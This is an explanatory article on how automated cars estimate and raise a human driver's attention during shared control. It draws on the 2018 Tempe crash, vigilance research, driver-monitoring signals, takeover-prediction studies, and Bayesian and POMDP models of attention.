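# Estimating and influencing human attention in shared control

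## Shared control and the person who must stay attentive

In shared control, a person and an automated system both act on, or are responsible for, the same task. For example, a driver shares control with a car that can steer itself. Shared control often depends on the person noticing something and acting in time, but the system cannot directly measure whether the person is ready to do so. Researchers have therefore tried to estimate a person's attention from what a machine can measure, and to raise that attention before the task requires it. Most of this work concerns driving, and a fatal crash in 2018 shows the problem in unusual detail.

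### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo, driven at the time by an experimental system that the ride-hailing company Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had added. A safety operator sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over if something went wrong. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the trip from the car's sensor logs, a camera that faced the operator, and records of her phone activity. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the timeline in fractions of a second.

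Uber's procedures required the operator to monitor both the road and the driving system, and to intervene in an emergency. She had to keep her hands hovering above the wheel and a foot above the brake, and to note unusual events on a tablet. Company policy forbade phone use, but her account was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she had put her phone at the bottom of the centre console. The car was moving on public roads for 31.5 minutes before the crash, and she spent 34 percent of that time looking down towards the console, including one look that lasted 26.5 seconds. She looked down 23 times in roughly the last three minutes. She later told investigators that she had been attending to the tablet just before the impact, but the tablet's log showed no interaction.

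The car's radar first detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was doing 44 mph. The operator had just looked down again. The software classed the pedestrian as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, and later as a bicycle. Each time the label changed, the software discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions, so it could not work out that she was crossing the road. It did not predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before impact. Because Uber's engineers had worried about false alarms and needless hard braking, they had built in a one-second pause for this situation, during which the system withheld braking and left the operator to take over. The system made no sound when the pause began, and its first alert came 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator had looked up unprompted about a second before impact. She began to steer with 0.02 seconds left and braked after the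 car had hit the pedestrian.

The NTSB thought an attentive driver could have avoided the collision. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, and from then on a driver scanning the road normally would have had the pedestrian in view under the streetlights. Full braking within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped the car in time. Because it was uncertain when an attentive operator would first have seen the pedestrian, investigators estimated that the time available to notice her and begin responding was 2 to 4 seconds. So the plan to leave emergencies to the operator could have worked if the operator had been watching the road. But the one-second pause was silent and did not change according to whether she was watching the road or a television show.

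A camera was pointed at her the whole time, but Uber used such video only for occasional checks after the fact, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had checked hers. The company had some warning of the general problem, because between April 2017 and February 2018 it had identified 18 operators who broke the phone rule. About five months before the crash, it had also stopped putting a second employee in each test car, which removed a second observer and, in the NTSB's view, a constant reminder to the person at the wheel.

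The log records an alert about nineteen and a half minutes before the crash, when the system was about to disengage. The operator took manual control three seconds later, recorded the event on the tablet and switched the system back on. The show was already streaming by then. Whatever she was looking at when the alert sounded, she could respond to a clear request within seconds. For the next nineteen minutes, the tablet required no response from her, so nothing in the car checked whether she was still watching the road.

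### What the task asks of the person

A hand-off is the moment when the system passes a decision, or the whole task, to the person. In the Tempe crash, the hand-off in effect came 1.2 seconds before impact, and the operator had no way of knowing it had happened. Whether a hand-off succeeds depends on the person's attentional state, which is how ready they are at that moment to notice and handle whatever the task may require.

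This definition is based on readiness rather than on where the person is looking. Calinescu, Alasmari and Gleirscher (2021), in *Maintaining driver attentiveness in shared-control autonomous driving*, define the states similarly for a system that keeps a car in its lane on motorways at up to 60 km/h. An attentive driver can take over in time even at the highest permitted speed. If an inattentive driver does not recover within a fixed period, for which they cite a British proposal of 15 seconds, the car must perform an emergency manoeuvre, such as stopping. A semi-attentive driver falls in between, and the car can alert them before their attention declines further. The classification also depends on speed, since a driver who needs several seconds to take over may be ready enough in a slow queue but not at full speed.

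How ready the person must be depends on how the designers have divided the work. The usual terms come from SAE International's engineering standard *J3016* (2021), which sorts driving automation into six levels, three of them relevant here.

- At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road throughout, supervise the car, and step in at once without being asked.
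- At Level 3, the system does all of the driving under certain conditions. The person need not supervise it but must stay fit to drive, and must respond when the system asks for help or when something in the car has evidently failed. The system can normally go on driving for at least several seconds after it has asked.
- At Level 4, within the conditions for which its makers designed it, the system asks for nothing that it cannot do without. It may invite a passenger to drive, but it has to bring the car to a safe condition by itself if nobody accepts.

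Calinescu and colleagues argue that attention still matters at Level 4. If a car reaches the limit of what it can handle and no one responds to its request for help, it may have to stop in a motorway lane, and passengers would want such stops to be rare. Inattention can lead to a fatal crash at Levels 2 and 3, but at Level 4 it is more likely to lead to repeated emergency stops.

The levels describe what the designers intend, so a driver who falls asleep does not change the car's level. This helps explain the operator's awkward position in Tempe. The NTSB judged that Uber was aiming at Level 4, where the person in the driver's seat is a passenger. But the system was unfinished, so the operator had to watch continuously and intervene unasked, roughly as a Level 2 driver must. She had completed that route 73 times with the system driving, and on most trips the car gave her little to do.

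### Why watching gets worse with time

The NTSB attributed the operator's distraction to automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a system less as it proves reliable. It cited research in which people were worse at detecting failures when failures were rare. If this explanation is right, improving the automation makes its remaining failures harder to catch.

An older and more general result about watch-keeping comes from the Second World War, when British airborne radar observers searched for German submarines over the Bay of Biscay. The longer they were on watch, the more often they missed the blips on their screens, though they were trained and had every reason to try hard. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why their performance declined. In his Clock Test, reported in 1948, subjects watched a simulated radar display for occasional signals for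 two hours. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review chapter on tank crews, reports that detection accuracy fell by about 10 percent after half an hour and then continued to fall more slowly.

Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement, and they have reproduced it many times. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, the decline is typically complete 20 to 35 minutes into the task, with at least half of it in the first 15 minutes. Nineteen minutes without a request is therefore long enough for much of this decline to occur. The Tempe crash is not a clear example, though, because Uber's operator was not watching for about a third of the time, whereas Mackworth's subjects missed things even while watching. Designers of a system that relies on a person should address both problems, since a remedy for one, such as confiscating the phone, may do little for the other.

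What exactly declines is a matter of dispute. An observer may miss a signal because it no longer stands out from the background. Or the observer may be able to tell it apart as well as before but have become more reluctant to report it, perhaps having learnt that real signals are rare. Signal detection theory, a standard method for studying perception, separates these explanations with the help of false alarms. Let H be the proportion of real signals that the observer reports, and F the proportion of non-signals that the observer reports by mistake. Sensitivity is then

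d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve.

Suppose an observer at first reports 80 percent of signals, with false alarms on 10 percent of non-signals, and an hour later reports 60 percent of signals, with false alarms on 3 percent. The observer detects far fewer signals, but d′ is about 2.1 in both cases. The observer can still tell signals from non-signals as well as before, but now requires more evidence before reporting a signal.

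In many vigilance experiments, false alarms tend to fall along with correct detections over time. *Vigilance and Target Detection* concludes that correct detections often fall because observers become more cautious about responding, with no loss of sensitivity. Perceptual sensitivity seems to decline mainly in very demanding tasks, for instance where signals are faint, events come quickly or the observer must hold something in memory.

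If people become cautious because so little happens, more frequent events might help. There is some support for this in the same literature. Observers detect signals faster and more accurately when signals are frequent, and those trained with frequent signals continue to do better afterwards. But these findings don't show that a driver who answers regular questions on a screen will spot a pedestrian sooner, because the question and the pedestrian are different signals in different places. The laboratory results also don't carry over simply to complicated tasks. One experimenter asked people to watch three displays at once and found the decline from the first signal. Others used between 6 and 36 sources of signals and found little or no decline over several hours, although their subjects still missed many signals throughout.

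### Attention as a hidden variable

A system that shares control with a person cannot assume that the person is attentive just because they are trained or were attentive ten minutes ago. Attention is a hidden variable. The system cannot observe it directly, but can observe things it affects, such as where the driver is looking or how long they take to reply. A slow reply makes inattention more likely but does not prove it, since an alert driver may also be slow when the question is hard.

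A system can estimate a hidden variable like attention by combining such clues to judge how likely the person is to be attentive. It can also influence the person's attention, because attention, unlike eyesight, may change within seconds if something prompts it. After the crash, Uber installed a camera system that does a little of both. When the operator in the driver's seat has looked away from the road for several seconds, the system sounds an alert in the car at once and sends a report to a supervisor.

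Pant, Thoravi Kumaravel and colleagues make a more ambitious proposal in *Modeling and Influencing Human Attentiveness in Autonomy-to-Human Perception Hand-offs*. They imagine a car approaching a partly hidden stop sign in an area where most intersections have one. The car already has a rough estimate of the driver's attention from a monitor that tracks gaze, posture or hand position.

Suppose first that the car cannot identify the sign with confidence. It asks the driver what the sign is and uses the answer to decide whether to stop. Pant and colleagues call this a perception hand-off, because the driver takes over only the recognition of an object. The car still steers and brakes, which avoids the abrupt change of control of a full takeover.

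Suppose instead that the car has recognised the sign. It may still ask the driver the question. This is an attention question, a prompt whose answer the system does not need. (A prompt is any message, question or action by which the system calls for a person's response.) The reply helps the car update its estimate of the driver's attention, and answering may bring that attention back to the road in time for a later sign that the car cannot read. An attention question may not appear while a question that the car needs answered is on the screen, and must give way if one arises.

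Asking the driver a question is appealing because one simple action both tests attention and raises it. This also makes the answers hard to interpret, since a quick reply reflects the driver's state after the question has interrupted them. The operator in Tempe, for example, replied to an alert in three seconds while a television show was running. Pant and colleagues built a formal model of the driver's attention and measured the effect of such questions in an online experiment. They also surveyed 56 people, 45 of whom said they would want their car to ask non-critical questions if it helped them respond faster and more accurately when it mattered. That is encouraging, but it is a stated preference about a hypothetical car, and the survey question assumed the benefit.

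On North Mill Avenue, Uber's software labeled the pedestrian an unknown object for the first time 5.2 seconds before impact. A car built for perception hand-offs could have asked the operator what the object was. By the NTSB's figures, braking had to begin within 3.5 seconds of the first radar detection, which would have left about three seconds for her to hear the question, look up, find the pedestrian and answer, and for the car to act on the answer. An operator who was already watching might have managed it, but an easy question some time earlier would have been more useful for one who had just looked down at her phone.

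## What attention signals measure and why they mislead

A car has to estimate its driver's attention from what its sensors can record, such as where the eyes point or how long the driver takes to answer a request. But being ready to take over involves several abilities, and most signals reflect only one of them, so a signal can look normal when the driver isn't ready.

### Four parts of readiness

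In *Human-Aware Agentic Driving*, Feng (2026) separates four parts of a driver's readiness: whether they are looking at the road, whether they understand what is happening, whether they intend to step in, and whether they could then handle the car. The paper synthesizes earlier research and presents no new data. In its main example, a car approaching unfamiliar roadworks asks the driver to pause a film and look ahead. The driver glances up and says, "I'm ready." The glance may mean the driver understood the roadworks, or only that they did as the car asked. The reply may express trust in the car, a wish to cooperate, or real readiness to drive.

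A driver can lack any one of the four while having the others. They may stare at the roadworks without working out which lane is open. They may understand the scene but assume the car will deal with it. Or they may mean to take over but steer badly, because their hands and eyes have had only a second or two to adjust. Feng notes that these abilities return at different rates after an interruption, so a driver's first touch of the wheel is an incomplete measure of readiness.

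No single signal is enough. Gaze indicates where the driver is looking, while a correct answer to a question about the road suggests that the driver understands the situation. An intention may stay hidden until the driver acts or speaks. Ability shows most clearly once the driver has control, which is too late to inform the car's decision about whether to hand it over.

### Where the inferences fail

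| Signal | What the sensor records | What designers infer |
|---|---|---|
| Gaze direction | Where the head and pupils point, from a cabin camera or eye-tracking glasses | Whether the driver is watching the road |
| Eye closure | How often, and for how long, the eyelids cover the eyes | Sleepiness |
| Hands on the wheel | Touch on the rim, or small turning forces | Whether the driver is in a position to steer |
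| Heart rate | Blood flow under the skin, from reflected light | Workload, stress, drowsiness |
| Skin response | How well the skin conducts electricity, which rises with sweat | Arousal and stress |
| EEG (electroencephalography) | Small voltages on the scalp | Alertness and workload |
| Driving performance | Steering, pedal use, speed and lane position | How well the driver is controlling the car |
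| Response time | Seconds from a request to the first action | How ready the driver was |
| Self-report | Spoken answers or ratings on a scale | Workload, or how ready the driver feels |

Gaze is a close measure of the attention a Level 2 car has to monitor, but people can look without noticing. Mackworth's subjects missed signals on a display they were watching. Looking away isn't always inattention, either. Uber's operators had to note unusual events on a tablet, so a monitor that treated every look away from the road as inattention would have flagged them for doing a required task.

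Eye closure can reveal that a driver is falling asleep, but it does not detect distraction, because a distracted driver's eyes are open. In June 2020 a United Nations forum adopted a rule for automated lane-keeping systems. As Calinescu and colleagues describe it, the car must check that the driver is in the seat, belted and attentive. The rule proposes blinking, eye closure and conscious head or body movements as evidence of attentiveness, and it leaves the method to manufacturers. However, a driver engrossed in a film also blinks and moves. Such evidence may be adequate at Level 3, where the driver need only be able to respond to a request, but a Level 2 driver has to be watching the road, and blinking does not show that.

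A steering wheel sensor has a similar weakness, since a driver can hold the wheel with one hand and a phone with the other. It can also miss a careful driver. Uber told its operators to keep their hands hovering above the wheel, where a sensor that needs touch or turning force would not have detected them.

Signals from the body might reveal a state that the driver's behaviour does not. *When Context Dominates* (Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues, 2026) tested several of these signals on 38 drivers in a simulator. The car drove itself until a recorded voice asked the driver to take control. Sometimes a pedestrian had entered the road, and sometimes a stopped or crashed vehicle blocked the left lane. Before the request, drivers had no other task, held a conversation, or did a memory test of remembering what they had heard two items earlier.

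Sudden rises in skin conductance fell from about 4.9 per episode with no task to about 2 during the memory test, which should have increased them if sweating were a simple sign of mental effort. Azimi and colleagues suggest that waiting for a rare emergency with nothing else to do is itself tense, or that drivers neglected the test to watch the road. If the first explanation is right, a driver who sweats little could be absorbed in something else, while one who sweats more could be watching the road. However, the episodes may simply have differed in length, since a longer recording contains more rises and the number of rises per minute did not differ reliably between tasks.

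Heart signals raise a more basic problem, which is whether the sensor has counted the beats correctly. Researchers often look at how much the time between beats varies, because variation tends to fall under mental strain. A common measure is

RMSSD = √[ the average of (Iₖ₊₁ − Iₖ)² ],

where Iₖ is the interval between one heartbeat and the next, in milliseconds, and the average runs over all pairs of neighbouring intervals. Squaring gives large differences great weight. Take 25 seconds of data from a heart that beats about every 800 milliseconds, with a true RMSSD of 40. If the sensor misses one beat, one interval doubles to 1,600 milliseconds, and RMSSD jumps to about 210.

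Something like this may have happened in the simulator. Azimi and colleagues report an average RMSSD of 195 milliseconds with no task. *DeepTake* (Pakdamanian, Sheng and colleagues, 2020), a study of takeovers that also measured pulse with a wearable sensor, lists values from 25 to 43. Azimi's team discarded a stretch of data only if neighbouring intervals differed by more than 2.5 seconds, so they would have kept data with a single missed beat. They found no reliable overall difference between tasks, but a measurement this noisy could easily have hidden one.

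EEG records brain activity more directly, and some studies have linked changes in it to alertness and workload. But blinks, eye movements and tense muscles in the face and scalp also produce voltages, often larger ones, and a driver checking the road produces all three. Azimi and colleagues used an optical method, shining near-infrared light through the forehead to estimate blood oxygen in the front of the brain. Memory tests usually raise this oxygen level. In the simulator, it was lower in two of the conditions with an extra task than when drivers with no extra task met the pedestrian. They suggest that driving and the extra task may compete for the brain's resources, or that the drivers with no extra task may have been the ones under strain. Designers would need to know which explanation is right before a monitoring system could use the signal.

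Driving performance is what everyone ultimately cares about, but there is little of it to measure while the automation is driving, and once the driver takes over it depends heavily on the situation on the road. In the same simulator, drivers took about 15 seconds to complete the manoeuvre for the pedestrian and about 8.6 seconds for the blocked lane. The memory test changed these times by only 0.05 seconds, so a system that treated long manoeuvres as a sign of distraction would mostly have detected the presence of a pedestrian.

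Data from real roads also suggest that traffic explains much of what drivers do. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) predicted takeovers from the motion of vehicles, without using driver sensors. Given one interval with a takeover and one without, its models would correctly identify the one with the takeover 72 to 77 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

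Response time depends on what counts as a response. Azimi and colleagues count the manoeuvre as started when the driver presses a pedal by more than 1 percent or turns the wheel by more than one degree. In the studies that Pakdamanian and colleagues review, the times range from 0.87 seconds for touching the brake to 40 seconds for getting the car fully under control. They also cite research in which the speed and quality of takeovers appeared to be independent. As the operator's quick reply to an alert in Tempe showed, response speed is weak evidence of what a driver was doing before the request.

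Self-reports are easy to collect and sometimes the only way to learn how a driver feels, but they can be a poor guide to measured performance. After each takeover, the drivers in the simulator rated how demanding it was and how well they did. Those who had been doing the memory test reported less mental demand and rated their performance higher than when they had no task (7.9 against 6.1), though their manoeuvres took just as long. They may have been comparing the takeover with the memory test.

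### How often an alarm is right

Even a signal that usually points the right way can produce mostly false alarms if inattention is rare. Suppose that a driver is inattentive 5 percent of the time, and that a monitor checks at regular moments. Its sensitivity is 90 percent, which means that it raises an alarm in 90 percent of the inattentive moments. Its specificity is 95 percent, so it stays silent in 95 percent of the attentive ones. If p is the share of moments in which the driver is inattentive, the share of alarms that are right is

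(sensitivity × p) / [sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)]
= 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.0475)
≈ 0.49.

In a thousand checks, the driver is inattentive 50 times, and the monitor catches 45 of them. It also raises an alarm in 47 or 48 of the 950 checks when the driver is attentive, so slightly more than half of its alarms are false. The absence of an alarm is much more reliable, since the driver is inattentive in only about 0.6 percent of the checks without one.

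The share of alarms that are correct depends on the driver as much as on the monitor. With the same monitor, about 90 percent of alarms would be correct for a driver who is inattentive 34 percent of the time (the share of the trip that the operator in Tempe spent looking down), but only about 15 percent for a driver who is inattentive 1 percent of the time. Interpreting the monitor's reading therefore requires an estimate of how often that driver is inattentive.

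In the original example, a monitor that checked every ten seconds would also produce about 17 false alarms an hour. Specificity would have to rise from 95 to about 99.5 percent, with the same sensitivity, for nine in ten alarms to be right. Combining several checks can help, but only if their errors differ. For example, a camera that cannot see a driver's eyes through sunglasses will probably fail on the next check as well.

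The example also shows why accuracy, the share of all judgements that are correct, can mislead. This monitor's accuracy is 94.75 percent, slightly lower than the 95 percent that a monitor would achieve by never raising an alarm.

### Combining the signals in DeepTake

If each signal covers only part of readiness, the obvious remedy is to use many at once. DeepTake, the system that Pakdamanian and colleagues built, is a neural network that takes in eye movements, pulse, skin response, the car's speed and position, the driver's current distraction, and answers to a survey on workload and stress. It uses sensor data from the ten seconds before a takeover request, and predicts three things about what happens next:

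- whether the driver will take over at all;
- how long this will take, sorted into under 2.6 seconds, 2.6 to 6.1 seconds, and over 6.1 seconds;
- how good the takeover will be, sorted into three classes by how far the car moves sideways. Moving over by about one lane to avoid an obstacle counts as best, swerving further as worse, and staying in the blocked lane as worst.

The network was right 96 percent of the time on the first question, 93 percent on the second and 83 percent on the third. The best of the six simpler methods, which was based on decision trees, reached 92, 73 and 82 percent. So the network was much more accurate only at predicting response time, the second question. Its accuracy there fell to 77 percent when the researchers divided response times into five classes instead of three.

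Pakdamanian's team recruited only 20 people, aged 18 to 30, through their university and had to drop three because of missing data. The remaining 17 sat at a 30-inch monitor with a gaming wheel and talked, used their phones, read or did arithmetic while the simulated car drove. Each went through 45 takeover situations, for a total of 765. The paper reports about two million observations, but that figure counts every sensor sample.

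The situations themselves complicate the first prediction. In each set of 15, six were genuine alarms, six were false alarms, and in three the car failed to warn of a real hazard. The label for intention depended on whether the driver pressed two buttons to take control. Under that rule, a driver who looked up, saw an empty road and sensibly ignored a false alarm would apparently count as having no intention to take over. In Feng's terms, the label mixes intention with understanding. (Feng is also one of DeepTake's authors.)

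Some classes were much rarer than others, so the researchers generated synthetic examples to balance them. This is a common way to train a network, but it makes the accuracy figures harder to apply to a real car, where failures to respond may be rare. The limitations listed in the paper include the crude simulator, the lack of real-world data and possible over-reliance on a few features.

Whether 83 or 96 percent is good enough depends on what happens after a mistake. Calinescu and colleagues planned to use DeepTake to classify drivers as attentive, semi-attentive or inattentive, and they consider it sufficient because their car can stop safely by itself. They also planned to lower the estimate of attention whenever the sensor readings fell within a range where tests had not shown the network's output to be stable. A wrong prediction of readiness would be much more dangerous in a Level 2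 car, which depends on its driver to catch its failures.

Later work has raised doubts about the moments that matter most. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving*, a paper from 2026, argues that models of this kind struggle in the first three seconds after a hand-off, when the driver's state is changing quickly and training data are scarce. It cites one study limited to a three-second window that achieved an F1 score of 64 percent. (F1 balances the share of alarms that are right against the share of cases caught.)

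### Predicting takeovers on real roads

A much larger test outside the laboratory shows how easily a prediction can look better than it is. *BATON* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) collects recordings that drivers made in their own cars while using Level 2 assistance. The part used for testing covers 162 hours, 150 drivers and 1,793 takeovers. A model must predict from five seconds of data whether the driver will take back control within the next three seconds.

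The main score is roughly the share of a model's takeover alarms that are correct, averaged over stricter and looser alarm thresholds. Random guessing scores about the base rate. When the data included the driver's steering and pedal inputs, a standard model scored 0.478 against a base rate of 0.120. When the researchers hid those inputs and used only data that ended at least a second before the driver began to act, the score fell to 0.056, against a base rate of 0.035. Almost all of the model's apparent ability to predict takeovers had come from detecting ones already under way.

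Better models and longer recordings hardly helped. The strongest model reached 0.070 without the driver's inputs, although the data still included cabin video and a camera-based monitor's readings of distraction and eye state. When Wang and colleagues allowed at most one false alarm per hour of driving, the best model given the driver's inputs caught 28 percent of takeovers, while no model caught more than 2 percent without them.

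Openpilot, a driver-assistance system, already estimates the chance that it is about to be switched off, and the researchers tested those estimates too. On the 26 routes whose logs included them, openpilot's estimates scored 0.293 against a base rate of 0.122, while the researchers' own model scored 0.771. The gap may overstate their model's advantage, because only five of the 26 routes came from the data reserved for testing.

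These results do not refute DeepTake, because it predicts how drivers respond to a request, whereas drivers in *BATON* started more than 90% of takeovers themselves. An attentive driver may see no reason to intervene, so a model can measure attention well and still fail to predict takeovers. Wang and colleagues think richer sensing of the driver, such as gaze tracking or physiology, is the most plausible way forward, but their recordings contain no eye-tracking or physiological data to test this. The simulator results on skin response and heart rate give some reason to expect more from gaze than from physiology.

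## Modelling attention as a hidden state

A system that combines weak signals over time has to weight each one appropriately, which is a problem in probability. Influential early work that treated attention as a problem of this kind concerned office software that interrupted people at bad moments.

### The cost of an interruption

Eric Horvitz, Andy Jacobs and David Hovel of Microsoft Research set out the approach in *Attention-Sensitive Alerting* (1999), which describes an email system called Priorities. Software cannot observe how deeply someone is concentrating. It can assign a probability to each possible state of attention, using evidence such as the person's calendar and recent activity at the computer. It can then calculate

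expected cost of interrupting = Σ P(state | evidence) × cost of interrupting in that state,

where the sum runs over the possible states. If this cost is lower than the expected cost of letting the message wait, the software alerts the person now.

Suppose that interrupting someone does 10 units of harm if they are concentrating and 1 if they are not, and that delaying the message does 5. If there is a 70 percent chance that they are concentrating, the expected harm of interrupting is 7.3, so the software should delay the message. At 30 percent, the expected harm is 3.7, so it should send the message immediately. Horvitz, Carl Kadie, Tim Paek and Hovel extended this reasoning in *Models of Attention in Computing and Communication* (2003) to a system that also chose which of a person's devices should receive a message.

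A person's concentration on something else is a reason to hold back an email, but in shared control it may be a reason to prompt the driver, whose attention is needed on the road. The car also has to base each estimate of the driver's attention partly on the previous one, and account for how its own prompts may change the driver's state.

### The parts of the model

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) handles both requirements. It is a model for choosing actions when the system cannot directly see the relevant state of the world. *Improving Automated Driving through Planning with Human Internal States* (Sunberg and Kochenderfer, 2020) gives the standard definition, which has seven parts. The right-hand column below shows how Pant and colleagues apply them to a driver who answers questions about objects on the road.

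| Part | What it specifies | For the driver |
|---|---|---|
| States | Every condition that matters to the decision | Attention level, combined with the time elapsed in a question |
| Actions | What the system can do | Ask nothing, ask an attention question, or ask a hand-off question |
| Transition model | The probability of each next state, given the current state and action | How likely attention is to rise or fall, with or without a question |
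| Observations | What the system can receive | No answer, a correct answer, or an incorrect answer |
| Observation model | The probability of each observation, given the state and action | How likely each kind of answer is at each attention level |
| Reward | A number for how good each outcome is | Credit for correct answers, with a small charge for each attention question |
| Discount factor | How much less a later reward counts | 0.99 per step |

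"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, and not on how the person came to be in that state. "Partially observable" means that the system sees only the observations. It therefore keeps a belief, which is a probability for every state, and follows a policy that selects an action for each belief. (Finding a good policy is a separate problem, which comes after the model.)

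Keeping a belief about a hidden state takes more computation than reacting to sensor readings. Sunberg and Kochenderfer tested whether the extra computation is worthwhile, using a simulated car that had to cross a four-lane freeway from the rightmost lane to the leftmost within a set distance. The car could measure the positions and speeds of other cars, but not whether their drivers were aggressive or timid. Simpler planners treated all uncertainty about those drivers as noise that observation could not reduce. Compared with them, a planner that inferred each driver's disposition typically either halved the rate of unsafe situations or raised the success rate by half. This is good evidence that a hidden human state can be worth modelling. However, the simulated drivers followed the same kind of equations that the planner used to interpret them, and real drivers are unlikely to fit those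 equations as well.

### A clock inside the state

The state in Pant and colleagues' model includes a clock because silence one second after a question means something different from silence four seconds after it. Drivers have four seconds to answer. The version used to develop a policy divides this period into three steps of about 1.33 seconds. The clock is 0 when there is no question on the screen. It counts 1, 2, 3 during an attention question and −1, −2, −3 during a hand-off question, and it returns to 0 when the driver answers or runs out of time. If the car needs help while an attention question is on the screen, the clock jumps to −1. Seven clock values and two attention levels make 14 states.

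Unlike in the standard definition, the next state in this design depends on what the driver has just done as well as on the previous state and action, because an answer ends the question. Pant and colleagues recover the standard form by adding the latest observation to the state. This triples the number of states but lets them use an established method to estimate the probabilities from experimental data.

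The model could also use gaze or posture as observations, but the online experiment behind it recorded only answers. The working version therefore has no observations between questions and updates its belief using only the transition probabilities. The two kinds of question look identical to the driver, so the model uses the same answer probabilities for both.

The model links the "attentive" state to quick, correct answers and the "inattentive" state to slow, wrong or missing ones, but a driver in the "attentive" state would not necessarily notice a pedestrian. In terms of Feng's four parts of readiness, a driver might look at the road and identify objects promptly without intending to take over. A model with two states cannot represent that driver, although a designer could add states to separate the cases if observations could tell them apart.

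### Updating the belief

After each observation, the system revises its belief using Bayes' rule. Let b(s) be the old probability of state s, a the action that the system took, and o what it then observed. The new probability of a state s′ is

b′(s′) = P(o | s′, a) × Σ P(s′ | s, a) b(s) / N.

The sum over all the old states s gives the probability of each new state s′ before the system takes the observation into account. The factor P(o | s′, a) then raises the probability of states that make the observation likely and lowers that of the others. Dividing by N, the total over all the new states, makes the probabilities add up to 1.

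A simplified case with two states, no clock and invented probabilities shows how this works. Suppose the system's belief that the driver is attentive is 0.70. At each step, an attentive driver has a 0.10 chance of drifting out of attention, and an inattentive one has a 0.05 chance of drifting back. The prediction for the next step is

0.90 × 0.70 + 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.645.

A camera now finds the driver's eyes on the road. This happens with probability 0.9 if the driver is attentive and 0.5 if not, so the new belief is

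(0.9 × 0.645) / (0.9 × 0.645 + 0.5 × 0.355) ≈ 0.77.

Suppose that instead of using the camera, the system asks a question. An attentive driver answers quickly with probability 0.8, and an inattentive one with probability 0.4. No quick answer comes. The probabilities of that are 0.2 and 0.6, so

(0.2 × 0.645) / (0.2 × 0.645 + 0.6 × 0.355) ≈ 0.38.

The same calculation gives the belief after each of the four possible observations.

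| Observation | Probability if attentive | Probability if inattentive | Belief in "attentive" afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eyes on the road | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.77 |
| Eyes off the road | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.27 |
| Quick answer | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.78 |
| No quick answer | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.38 |

The strength of an observation as evidence depends on the ratio between its probabilities for attentive and inattentive drivers. Attentive drivers are only 1.8 times as likely as inattentive ones to have their eyes on the road, so seeing this modestly raises the belief that the driver is attentive. Inattentive drivers are five times as likely to have their eyes off the road, so seeing that lowers the belief a great deal. A quick answer is hardly better evidence of attention than eyes on the road, because with these numbers inattentive drivers often answer quickly too.

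The example also leaves out any effect of the question itself. If questions bring people's attention back, the transition model needs different probabilities for steps in which the system asks a question, and the predicted probability that the person is attentive should rise before the system considers the answer.

Without observations, the belief that the person is attentive moves towards a fixed value. Here that value is one third, because an attentive person is twice as likely to lose attention in a given step as an inattentive person is to regain it. Starting from 0.77, the belief falls below one half after six steps, so the system cannot rely on one good reading for long. How long depends on the length of a step. The same probabilities describe a very restless driver if a step lasts a second and a steady one if it lasts a minute.

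The Markov assumption is also a strong one, because it makes the chance of drifting away in this example 0.10 at every step, whether the driver has been watching for one minute or thirty. Research on vigilance suggests that time on watch matters, and a designer who wanted to model this effect would have to add time on watch to the state, much as Pant and colleagues added the clock.

### If attention stayed the same

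A simpler model leaves out the transitions and assumes that the person is either attentive or inattentive throughout. According to Pant and colleagues, Dorsa Sadigh and others made this assumption in earlier work in which a car acted to find out whether a nearby driver was paying attention.

A model that treats the driver's state as fixed accumulates evidence without limit. Suppose again that the probability that the driver is attentive starts at 70 percent, and that the camera detects the driver's eyes on the road ten times in a row. In the fixed-state model, the probability rises to 99.9 percent. If the driver then fails to answer quickly, it falls only to 99.6 percent. In the model with transitions, the probability reaches only 87 percent after the ten readings, and falls to 56 percent when the driver fails to answer quickly. This model gives more weight to recent evidence because the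 driver's state may have changed since the older readings.

Treating the state as fixed is reasonable for an encounter of a few seconds, or for a stable trait such as a tendency to drive aggressively. It is a poor choice for someone who must monitor a machine for half an hour, because after a long good record the model assigns a high probability to the person being attentive, and that estimate falls slowly when attention lapses.

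Both models also assume that the errors in the ten readings are independent. But a daydreaming driver may stare at the road for all ten, and either model would then count the same mistake ten times. One remedy is to split the "inattentive" state into looking away and staring blankly. The system would then need some other observation, such as the driver's answer to a question, to tell a blank stare from real watching.

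Calinescu and colleagues treat DeepTake's classification of the driver's state as correct, so their controller does not need to maintain a belief about it. This makes it easier to prove properties of the controller's behaviour, but the proofs are only as reliable as the classification. A controller that maintains a belief can respond differently to a 55 percent and a 95 percent chance of inattention, which a classifier would label the same.

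### Attention as a quantity

Attention may also be a matter of degree, which two or three levels represent crudely. Engineers often estimate continuous quantities with a Kalman filter. It describes the belief as a bell curve, with a mean for the best estimate and a variance for the uncertainty. In its simplest form, the filter predicts the new value and then moves towards the latest measurement:

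new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction),
K = prediction variance / (prediction variance + measurement variance).

If the prediction is 0.60 with variance 0.04, and the sensor reads 0.90 with variance 0.12, then the Kalman gain K is 0.25 and the new estimate is 0.675. The estimate moves only a quarter of the way toward the sensor reading because the sensor is less reliable than the prediction.

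*A General Set-Based Framework for Cognitive State Estimation* (Jeevanandam and Jain, 2026) lists ten earlier systems for estimating a person's mental state while they work with automation. Three use Kalman filters, including one that estimates drivers' trust in Level 3 automation from eye tracking, their use of the system, and events such as false alarms. Seven of the ten estimate trust and four estimate workload. None estimates attention itself, so this field provides more evidence about the methods than about how well they would work for attention.

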